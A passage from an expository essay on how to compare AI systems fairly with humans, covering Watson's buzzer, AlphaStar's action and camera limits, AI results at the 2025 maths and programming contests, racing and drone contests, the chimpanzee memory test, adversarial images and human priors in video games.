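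Kasparov's next big computer match, against Deep Junior in 2003, had rules that dealt with several of his complaints. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) describes them. Kasparov received a working copy of a recent version of the program, and the arbiter received the machine's log after every game. Neither side could drag out a drawn position just to tire Kasparov or to make the machine lose time while its operator typed. The programmers could still change whatever they liked between games.

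### Watson on *Jeopardy!*, 2011

*Jeopardy!* is an American television quiz in which three contestants compete to answer clues. When the host finishes reading a clue, a light comes on, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A contestant who answers wrongly loses money, and the others may then try. In February 2011 the show broadcast a two-game match between Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, and two of the show's most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

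The contestants played at IBM's research laboratory in front of the company's executives and clients. Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that Watson received each clue as electronic text the moment it appeared on the board. The producers left out clues that used sound or video, as they do for contestants who are deaf or blind. Watson had no speech recognition. Gondek, who worked on the system, told IT Jungle (2011) that IBM had found the rest of the task hard enough. An IBM representative quoted in Inside Science News Service's *IBM puts supercomputer in 'Jeopardy!'* (2011) said that Watson, unlike Deep Blue, was not changed after the practice match.

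Watson received the clues as text, so it didn't have to read them from a screen, but it was at a disadvantage because it couldn't hear the other players' answers. *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of how a wrong answer helps the remaining players. If a clue asks for a New Jersey university and someone wrongly says Princeton, anyone who heard that can be fairly sure the answer is Rutgers.

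Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Most of the argument since has been about the buzzer. Watson pressed the same kind of button as the others, using a mechanical thumb, and received an electronic signal when the light came on. Gondek stressed that Watson could only react to the signal, while the best human players anticipate the light and sometimes get in first. They do, but anticipating is risky. Markoff (2011) reports in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* that pressing too early locks a contestant out for about a quarter of a second, and that Watson, when confident, could press within 10 milliseconds of the light. In one round, Watson was first on 24 of 30 clues. IBM's researchers acknowledged that it had benefited from the "buzzer factor".

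Jennings wrote in Slate that games between people are more often won "by the fastest thumb than the fastest brain", and that he knew he couldn't beat Watson on speed. But both champions told Markoff that Watson's buzzing was not necessarily unfair. Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson edges Harvard students in Jeopardy quiz* quotes a harsher verdict that the games were "scrupulously fair" but Watson was not yet good enough to beat top players without its buzzer.

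Tesauro and colleagues at IBM estimated that Watson would win about 70% of the buzzes it contested with two players of this class. If all three had been equally fast on the buzzer, it would have won 33%. Watson could therefore answer more than twice as many contested clues without knowing anything more. The ten best players in the show's records tried to answer roughly 85% of ordinary clues and were right on about 91% of those, so all three contestants would often know the answer, and the buzzer would decide who gave it.

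Watson's speed on the buzzer can't fully explain its win, because buzzing quickly only loses money for a player who doesn't know the answers. Watson also had an advantage on the few clues where contestants bet part of their winnings and didn't buzz. It calculated its bets with a precision that Tesauro and colleagues say no person could match during a game.

Watson's win was not a fluke. Before the broadcast, it played 55 practice games against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions, and it won 39 of them, or 71%. Those games don't show how much the buzzer helped, since Watson used the same buzzer mechanism in all of them. The team could have estimated this with its simulator of the game, in which Watson's share of contested buzzes was adjustable. Setting that share to a third would give a rough idea of how often Watson would have won on knowledge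 and betting alone.

### NooK and bridge without the bidding, 2022

The organisers of a bridge contest in Paris in March 2022 removed a whole skill from the game. Eight world champions competed against the score of NooK, a program built by the French company NukkAI.

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners, who can't see each other's hands. It begins with an auction, in which the players bid on how many tricks their side will take and which suit, if any, will be trumps. Then one member of the winning pair, the declarer, plays both partners' hands and tries to take the promised number of tricks.

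In a bridge auction, players have only 35 possible bids, plus pass, double and redouble, to tell their partners about their 13 hidden cards. Partners agree in advance what their bids mean, and opponents are entitled to know the agreements. So a player has to work out what a partner's bid implies, decide how much to reveal to the other side, and judge when to bid purely to obstruct the opponents. A program that had learned a private system by playing with copies of itself might play very badly with a human partner.

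NukkAI's contest left all of this out. Each champion played as declarer against two computer opponents, and NooK played the same cards against the same opponents. The design was careful in one respect, because neither side could win by being dealt better hands. The 800 deals were split into 80 sets of ten, and NooK scored better in 67 sets.

The result supports the claim that NooK was the better declarer against those opponents when nobody had bid. It doesn't show that NooK was better at bridge. Even "better at card play" goes a little too far, because the auction also gives the declarer evidence. Bridge players count an ace as four points, a king as three, a queen as two and a jack as one, and someone with 12 points or more will usually open the bidding. If an opponent passed at the first opportunity and has since played an ace, a king and a queen, which make nine points, the missing king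 is probably in the other opponent's hand, because it would have brought the first opponent's total to 12. Champions make such inferences all the time, but they couldn't here because there was no auction.

The computer opponents also limit what the NooK result shows. They were among the best bridge programs but well below expert humans, and beating weak defenders may require different habits from beating strong ones. Still, readers can tell fairly exactly which part of the game the result covers, which isn't true of most matches.

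### Mathematics and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write proofs by hand in two sessions of four and a half hours. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve about a dozen problems. AI developers have entered their systems in both contests or tested them on the same problems alongside the contestants, under conditions that varied more than the headlines about the results.

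| Contest and entrant | Score | Time | Tools and attempts | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, students | 35 of 42 for gold; five had full marks | 2 × 4.5 hours | Pen and paper, working alone | Official markers |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI | 35 of 42 | 2 × 4.5 hours | No tools or internet; number of parallel attempts not announced | Three former medallists chosen by the company |
| IMO 2025, Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 | 2 × 4.5 hours | Several lines of thought in parallel, combined by the system | Official markers |
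| ICPC 2025, best human team | 11 of 12 | 5 hours | Three people, one computer | Automatic tests |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | 12 of 12 | 5 hours | Several models wrote programs and one chose which to submit | Automatic tests |
| ICPC 2025, Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 | 5 hours | Several copies wrote and ran code | Automatic tests |

The conditions for AI systems and human contestants had differed much more a year earlier, at the 2024 Olympiad. Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points, one short of gold, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days.

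Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an Olympiad gold medal as a boy, wrote in July 2025 that such changes can alter what a medal means. He imagined a team of six students whose leader bends the rules. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, or rewrite the problems in a more convenient form. The students might get calculators, textbooks and the internet, or work together while the leader steers them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, and quietly withdraw the team if none was any good. The students would still have written every answer, but a team that would normally miss bronze might reach gold. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI results with each other or with human medals unless someone other than the entrants set the testing method.

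At the 2025 Olympiad, both companies' systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within contest time, so extra days and human translation can't explain their scores. Official markers also graded Google DeepMind's proofs. The organisers could vouch for the proofs they marked, but said they couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. A developer whose system did badly could also have kept quiet, as in Tao's last case.

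Parallel attempts are the hardest part to judge. If a system writes many proofs at once and an engineer picks the best, the engineer supplies a skill that a student taking the exam needs. If the system picks, the score also measures its ability to tell good proofs from bad ones. This is closer to a student trying four approaches on scrap paper and writing up the one that works, although the student has to try them one after another within the time limit.

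Attempts count differently in programming, where the rules allow human teams to resubmit. OpenAI solved 11 of the 12 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. A human team would have received a 20-minute penalty for each of the eight failed submissions, or 160 minutes in all. But the ICPC ranks teams first by problems solved and uses time only to break ties, so 12 would still have beaten the best human team's 11. The common objection about repeated attempts therefore doesn't affect the ranking here, although the three students sharing one computer had far less computing power.

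In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that their AI systems had earned a perfect score at that year's Olympiad, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. The contest therefore had no problem that students could solve but AI systems couldn't. It also can't rank the best systems against the best students, because entrants with the full 42 points may still differ greatly in ability.

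### What a win can establish

A win shows that the system can beat that opponent under those rules. It refutes the claim that no machine could do so, which people once made about beating chess champions. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the machine had a better memory or faster reactions, provided the rules were public and nobody broke them.

A win in a match can't show which of the machine's advantages produced it, because the machine has them all at once. In every game, Kasparov faced Deep Blue's speed, its opening library, the help it had from grandmasters and its freedom from nerves. Even a hundred more games under the same rules would only have measured the combined advantage more precisely. As with AlphaStar, only games against a slowed-down machine could have shown how much its speed contributed.

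## Experiments that give the machine human limits

To find out which advantage won a game for a machine, experimenters usually add one human limit at a time and measure how much of the machine's lead remains. The limit might be a delay before the machine reacts, a cap on how often it acts, a narrower view or some error in its aim. This method applies Firestone's rule that machines should face the same limits as people.

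The experimenter can test the trained system as it is or retrain it under the new limit first. Suppose a program beats a champion in 90% of games, and a delay of a fifth of a second cuts that to 30%. The program learned to play without a delay, so it may be losing because it still aims at where its opponent used to be. If it wins 75% after retraining with the delay, most of the drop came from lack of practice. Testing the original program measures how much it relied on its speed, so the experimenter has to retrain it to find out how well a program can play without that speed.

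One limit can have little effect without another. A program that sees only part of a map can compensate by moving its view many times a second, so a narrow view may barely hurt its performance until the experimenter also limits how often it can act.

A cap on a program's average action rate is the weakest kind of limit. A program that makes 100 actions a minute for nine and a half minutes and then 1,500 a minute for the last 30 seconds averages 170, which is slow for a professional player of fast strategy games. If the decisive battle happens in those 30 seconds, the cap has hardly limited the program.

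In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of that program's designers, argues that changing how a player interacts with a game changes the game itself. Chess is much closer to a pure search problem when there is no clock, but a one-microsecond time limit makes it a contest in writing efficient code, with almost no room for planning.

### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players each run an economy, build an army and try to destroy the other's bases, all in real time. Each player sees only what their own units can see, and the screen shows only a small part of the map in detail. A player who controls individual units well in battle can beat a larger army.

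DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes StarCraft II matches from December 2018 in which the program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. TLO was partly handicapped because he played as Protoss, one of the game's three races, rather than his usual Zerg. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties directly from the game, covering everything its own units could see anywhere on the map. A person has to move the camera to get the same information, which takes actions and attention.

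DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed. The program averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 and 678 for the players MaNa and TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind added in a note that rapid-fire keys had raised TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

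DeepMind had also capped bursts of actions, but loosely. AlphaStar could take up to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute. The technology site Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*, pointed out that the program could apparently take all 50 in a single second.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the replays that MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second game reached 615 actions a minute, while AlphaStar's reached 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving orders to either. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while picking off MaNa's most vulnerable units and steering its own out of danger.

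Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. Once he excluded wasted clicks and routine orders, he couldn't confidently say that any of them exceeded about 450. One professional won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar needed a peak of nearly 500 even in the slowest of its wins over MaNa, and it made no wasted clicks. He concluded that its speed had substantially influenced the match.

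He acknowledges that he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, that he isn't an expert player, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. More importantly, replays can show that AlphaStar was faster in battle, but finding out whether it would have lost at a human pace required changing the program.

DeepMind first changed what AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, could see. It trained two new versions for the same length of time, one that could view the whole map and one that had to move a camera. The camera version was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings, but a prototype that used the camera lost a live game to the professional player MaNa in January 2019.

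Korzekwa suggests that AlphaStar may have lost to MaNa because the camera was hard to manage, because it had trained too briefly, or because MaNa had found a weakness it had always had. The internal ratings can't rule out a weakness shared by all versions of AlphaStar, since they came from games between those versions, and a program may never learn to defend against a tactic that none of its other versions uses. A single game is also weak evidence about the camera's effect.

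### AlphaStar under tighter limits

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that played under new limits, which DeepMind set in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to view the game through the game's camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. It also chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

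This version played anonymously on the public European server, against people who had agreed that they might face it. It ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Playing as Terran, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute, compared with 174 for its human opponents, but its fastest burst reached a rate of only 571 a minute, compared with 873 for theirs. The new limits had therefore reduced the peaks, which the averages quoted in January did not show.

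AlphaStar was no longer beating everyone. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while TLO's rating by the same method was 6,334. The earlier version specialised in one race on one map, while the later one played all three races on four maps, so the new limits may not explain all of the difference. According to Korzekwa, replays that players posted of suspected AlphaStar games also show mistakes unrelated to speed, such as placing buildings so that they trapped the program in its own base.

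DeepMind's internal experiments show more clearly what the action limit did. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with different limits and rated each over 11,000 games against other programs. On their scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "elite" computer opponent scores 603.

| Actions allowed, compared with the normal limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
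| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the number of actions AlphaStar was allowed made almost no difference. Even at a tenth of the original allowance, about two actions every five seconds, it was far stronger than the elite computer opponent, so a large part of its strength didn't depend on acting quickly. A larger allowance made the program worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent its training perfecting battle control instead of learning a variety of strategies.

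These results don't settle the argument about the first matches. The experiments used one map, one race and much less training than the final version had. The opponents were also programs that never misclick, and a burst of precise actions may be more effective against a person who can't match it.

The team also tested limits without retraining, on a version that had only learned to imitate human games. Imposing the normal action limit did not change how often it won against copies of itself, as one would expect of a program that had learned to act at a human pace. The camera had a larger effect. Versions trained by imitation beat the elite computer opponent in 96% of games with the whole map in view and 87% with the camera, so they failed to win about three times as often with the camera. DeepMind's earlier comparison found a smaller gap after further training, which suggests that a program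 can learn to use a camera well.

The later AlphaStar could still select groups of units anywhere on the map, which people can do only with groups they have set up beforehand. According to Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, it could also click on objects at the edge of the screen that showed too few pixels for an expert to see. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the extra selecting powers but say that the program didn't seem to exploit them, because it had learned from human play. They add that it aimed less accurately than people at places inside its view. TLO called the arrangement "very fair", though he was by then a member of the team. Occasional clicks that no person could make are a flaw in the comparison, but they could hardly explain a rank above 99.8% of players.

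### Shooting, fighting and team games

DeepMind ran a better test against people with its capture-the-flag agents, also in 2019. The agents played a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flag, and players who are hit return to their own base. The agents worked from a low-resolution screen image. They reacted faster than people and aimed better at close range, while people were better at hitting distant targets.

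When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy and reaction speed, the agents won less often, but still more often than people with comparable aim and reactions. The researchers also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, roughly the reaction time of a video game player. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents. Speed and aim therefore explain only part of the agents' lead. Unlike AlphaStar's internal ratings, this result comes from games against people.

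In 2017 Vlad Firoiu and colleagues trained a program that beat highly ranked players of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, but it reacted several times faster than a person can. In a 2018 study they imposed a human reaction time, and standard training methods quickly did worse. They then gave the program a model that predicted the present state of the game from its delayed view, and it could compete with professionals again.

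People have to predict where a moving ball will be, because the brain's picture of it is slightly out of date. Giving a program a delay therefore removes an unfair advantage and also makes prediction part of the task. If the program does badly with a delay, even after retraining, it may be because its design has no good way of predicting, and a different design might recover most of the lost performance.

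OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side battle game Dota 2, shows that a stated reaction time can do little to guarantee a fair comparison. In 2018 OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and said it had seen no sign that this changed how the program played. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of its competitive games when OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, although one human team beat it ten times in a row.

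A person waiting for a signal can respond in about 200 milliseconds at best. In the middle of a ten-player fight, a person also has to notice which of many events matters and choose a response. A fixed 200-millisecond delay lets the program react at nearly the best human speed every time. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook, who observed that the program still interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

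The delay left the other differences in place. OpenAI Five read the health and attack strength of every unit in sight at once, while a person has to click on each one. It could aim an ability by specifying the target and an exact offset, without moving a mouse. Choi notes that its five players also shared everything they saw, while human teammates have to tell one another. Both sides had to choose from a reduced set of characters. This restriction may have weakened the professionals, who practise with the full set, as well as making the game easier for the program to learn.

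### Racing and table tennis

These programs date from 2017 to 2019, and developers have since held similar contests with simulated cars and real machines. Racing makes a fair comparison easier because both sides can drive the same vehicle. They then differ only in what they sense, how quickly they respond and how finely they can steer.

Gran Turismo Sophy, built by Sony AI, raced against some of the world's best players of the driving game Gran Turismo in 2021. It lost the first team event by 86 points to 70 and won the second by 104 to 52. It received the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it. Human drivers can see cars behind them only by using a mirror or changing the view. Sophy adjusted its controls ten times a second, while the players' wheels and pedals sent 60 readings a second, which let the players steer more smoothly.

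The racing AI Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 usually quoted for professional athletes. Its developers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions set faster laps than the best human drivers. This is good evidence that Sophy didn't need its fast reactions to beat human lap times. But those versions drove alone on an unchanging track. A delay should matter more when another car swerves, so the test is weaker evidence about close racing.

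Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in a physical room. The drones had the same weight, shape and power. Swift carried its own camera and computer, and had motion sensors that gave it something like a sense of balance. The pilots stood on the ground and saw only video, but their video ran at 120 frames a second, while Swift's ran at 30.

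Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds and the human pilots in about 220. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about four metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. A pilot who knows the course can make up for most of this delay by planning ahead, but can't plan for a gust of air or a slightly wide turn. The races did not remove this gap, so they don't show how many of its 15 wins Swift would have kept with human reaction times.

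In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It navigated with a single forward-facing camera, which is closer to a pilot's view. However, its neural network sent commands directly to the motors, while a pilot has to move two sticks by hand.

In table tennis, the robot's body also differs from a human's. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot arm mounted on rails won 13 of 29 matches against human players. It beat all the beginners and about half of the intermediate players but none of the advanced ones. The robot couldn't serve, so the rules had to change. Sony AI's robot Ace, described in 2026, has beaten elite players. Cameras placed around the table let it see the ball from several directions at once, which no human player can do.

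An engineer could slow such a robot to human reaction times and limit it to two cameras at head height. But its arm would still have a different reach, and would not tire or have to keep a body balanced. Sports robots can now beat strong players, but these contests isolate the reasons much less well than the tests on Sophy or the capture-the-flag agents do.

### Averages, bodies and black boxes

Madan argues that limits of this kind can't make the two sides comparable. Even if AlphaStar and a professional had the same distribution of action rates, many of the person's actions would be wasted or slightly off target, and AlphaStar's would not. People also click less accurately when they hurry, a trade-off that a program limited only in how often it clicks doesn't face. It is also unclear whose limits to copy, since experts can start to decline as early as 24.

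The objection is right about exact equality. An aiming error that grew with speed would be more realistic than a simple cap, but it would still imitate only one feature of a human hand. But the experimenter doesn't always need equality, because a machine's win at a disadvantage is still good evidence. Korzekwa suggests that a reasonable limit for the machine is 215 actions a minute, the lowest combat peak at which a professional in his sample still won. Delay and aim could also be set a little worse than a good player's. A loss would be harder to interpret, because the limits might have been too harsh.

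*When Are We Done with Games?* (2019) proposes judging fairness by perception and movement alone. It treats each competitor as a black box, comparing what each can perceive and do and ignoring the processing in between. A machine's huge memory or millions of practice games would therefore not make a match unfair. Using this approach, the paper concluded that AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II or Dota 2, because its wins over top professionals had come in restricted versions of the games and limited forms of competition. The paper appeared two months before the results of AlphaStar's later version.

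The proposal is practical because organisers can compare delays and fields of view much more easily than computing power. It can help show who plays better under given conditions, but not who learned more efficiently, because it doesn't account for practice.

It is also hard to separate physical delay from thinking time. A person's reaction time includes the time signals take to travel along nerves and the time needed to recognise what has happened and decide what to do. If the rules make a machine wait 250 milliseconds before responding, it can spend nearly all of that time calculating, so it has more time to think than a person who reacts equally fast.

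Madan prefers to help the person rather than limit the machine, by slowing the game down and letting the person choose each action frame by frame.

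## Experiments that lift limits or remove side skills

Madan's slowed-down game would lift a limit on the person without changing the machine. Psychologists and AI researchers have run many experiments of this kind. They give one side practice, instructions, a tool or an easier way to answer, and see whether its score rises.

A higher score after the need for a side skill is removed is only weak evidence that the skill was the obstacle, because almost any help improves almost any score a little. A stricter test also includes problems that don't need the skill, where the score should stay the same. In the worked example, a calculator raises the person's score from 60% to 90% on problems with 20 steps of arithmetic, but it should not raise the score on the same problems without arithmetic. If both scores rose by ten points, arithmetic was probably not the obstacle, and the person may just have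 tried harder the second time.

### Practice

Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* reports that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat nine university students at a memory test in 2007. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing the order succeeds once in 120 tries. The shortest display, 210 milliseconds, is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen.

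At 650 milliseconds, Ayumu had no significant lead. Only the students got worse as the display time shortened. At 210 milliseconds, he was right about 80% of the time and the students between 20% and 40%. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, and stressed that both species had worked under "exactly identical conditions".

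Ayumu and the students used the same screen with the same timing, but their preparation differed. Ayumu had started learning the order of the numerals at the age of four and had practised an easier version of the memory test from about five. He then had ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student had one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained people the way Ayumu had been trained. Their subjects got 90% right, as Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) report in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*.

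Matsuzawa was unimpressed by the finding that practised people were as good as chimpanzees. WKNO FM (2014) describes him holding up the journal that reported it and telling a visitor, "Really, I cannot believe this." The station also asks why scientists would go to the trouble of training themselves to beat a chimpanzee, and one good answer is that the chimpanzee had trained too.

Practice doesn't fully explain Ayumu's performance, though. His mother, Ai, had worked with numerals since the 1980s and had the same ten sessions, but she scored below the students' average. So the 2007 result isn't a good basis for claims about chimpanzees in general. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* also notes that Ayumu may simply be an exceptional animal.

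People also seem to fall behind again when the test gets harder. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game that about 170 people played. On five numerals at the shortest exposure, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score. That figure somewhat overstates their ability, because the researchers picked the strong players after seeing the results, and because the game always used the numerals 1 to 5, so a player could work out a missed numeral by elimination. With nine numerals, the best player got only 18% right over 174 trials, while Ayumu reportedly got about 80% right with eight.

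Practice could still explain the whole gap between the players and Ayumu, since half the players had completed no more than 24 trials. In Roberts and Quillinan's data, each extra thousand trials was associated with about 11 percentage points more numerals correct, although people who are good at a game also tend to play it for longer. If practice is the full explanation, people with as much practice as Ayumu should match him on eight numerals. The evidence so far shows that practice closes the gap on five numerals, but nobody has trained people long enough to test whether it also does so on larger sets.

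Read and colleagues doubt that the test measures working memory at all. Ayumu did as well with a short look as with a long one, which suggests he relied on something more like a snapshot. The white squares may also have left an after-image of the numerals on the retina. If they are right, a contest with equal practice would be fair but would still provide little evidence about the ability that made the result famous.

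### Viewing time and answer options

An *adversarial image* is an image built to make an image-recognition program fail. It may be a photograph of a cat altered slightly so that the program answers "dog", or a pattern of coloured shapes that the program confidently labels "bagel". People seemed immune to such images, and many researchers took that as a sign that the programs process images in an alien way, even though people and programs had worked under different limits. People had looked at the images for as long as they liked and described them in their own words, while the networks of the 2010s made one pass through the image and had to pick from a fixed list of labels.

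In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) kept people from looking at images for long. They gave some of their ten networks an initial layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then computed image changes that would fool all ten. Thirty-eight people each saw images for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of masking patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes made people choose the wrong animal more often.

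Any noise makes a picture harder to see, so the team also showed people the same noise turned upside down. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but broke its alignment with the picture. Most people did worse with the aligned noise: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer offered was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane with noise computed to suggest a dog and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the suggested answer more often than chance, which reduced visibility alone can't explain.

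The effect was much weaker on people than on networks. The aligned noise fooled two networks that had played no part in its design between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down noise changed their answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases. About a third of the results for individual people showed no harm from the alignment, and people without a time limit were generally not fooled. Longer viewing time therefore accounts for part of the original difference, but what people do with that time may itself be a real difference between them and the networks. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which those networks lacked, help people recover.

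Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, changed the answer format instead. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and told most of them to guess which label a machine had given each image. In the first experiment, people saw 48 meaningless-looking patterns, each with the machine's label and another label drawn at random from the set. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing at random would give 50%, and a majority picked it for 45 of the 48 images.

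People might have picked the machine's label over a random one from colour alone, since a bagel and an orange blob are both orange. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the machine's second choice. For the orange blob this was "pretzel", which fits nearly as well as "bagel". People still leaned towards the machine's first choice on 71% of the images. In another version, people saw all 48 labels and were asked "What is this?", without being told to think like a machine. Their agreement with the machine was above chance for 81% of the images.

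With 48 labels, guessing would match the machine's answer only about 2% of the time, so an image can score above chance even if most people chose a different label. In a similar experiment with all 48 labels, the machine's answer was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images. People also had hints they wouldn't have in ordinary life, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that many could have recognised the objects without the labels.

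The fixed list of labels doesn't explain why a network labels a clear photograph of a panda "gibbon", because the correct label was on the list. Zhou and Firestone expect that people couldn't find the gibbon even if they were shown both labels, since some of the changes to such images are too small to alter a single pixel on a monitor.

### Prior knowledge

People learn new video games much faster than learning programs do, and one explanation is that games are full of things people already know about. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation by removing the familiar things. They built a simple game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, fetch a key and reach a door. They redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or the goal. A new group of 120 people played each version, told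 only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

| What the designers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so ladders and platforms don't stand out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead: enemies look like coins, the key looks dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
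| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players did, which suggests that people had been using the pictures to work out what to do. Hiding where the objects were hurt players' performance more than hiding what they were. With everything hidden, so many people gave up that the experimenters had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

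To check whether the redrawn games were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program with no knowledge of ladders or keys on versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the open space made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its network was built to treat similar patterns similarly. This is good evidence that most of the changes hurt people's play by keeping them from using what they already knew, though the program did not play the full game that people played.

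Prior knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. In a small pilot game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without, while the program needed about four million in both cases. Even 20 minutes at the pilot's rate would be only about 60,000 presses. However, people in the hardest version still had much other knowledge, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left, and that games have goals. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could hardly finish themselves even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

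Knowledge can also lower a score. In another small game, a robot and a princess stood in plain view, with rewards hidden in the empty space between them. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Instructions and answer formats for language models

Some tests have given people help that language models didn't get. One used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys" while ignoring "cabinets". Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that models handled the hardest of these sentences less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) that the people had first received instructions and training,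 while the models had to continue each sentence without either.

Lampinen put a short prompt with a few example sentences before each test item. With this prompt, which contained far less material than the human training, large models consistently beat the human results and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen then reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have been guessing on the hardest sentences before practice improved their scores.

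The models probably learned from the examples in the prompt what kind of text to expect, rather than the grammar itself. A handful of sentences adds very little to the billions a model has already been trained on, and a model that lacked the rule would be unlikely to learn it from so few. The people are more likely to have learned the task during the experiment, because their training was much longer, and they may have picked up a trick for the test. Ying and colleagues cite the study to show that comparisons need carefully matched conditions. It supports that conclusion better than it supports a ranking, since nobody gave the people Lampinen's short prompt and nothing else.

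Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied the answer format in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). The paper includes the comparison Millière and Rathkopf discuss, between a model's stated judgments and its probabilities for two sentences. Hu and Frank tested open models of many sizes on grammar, word prediction, analogies, and questions with a tempting wrong answer, using a more demanding and a less demanding format for each. In the analogy problems, for instance, a model either had to produce the answer or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one.

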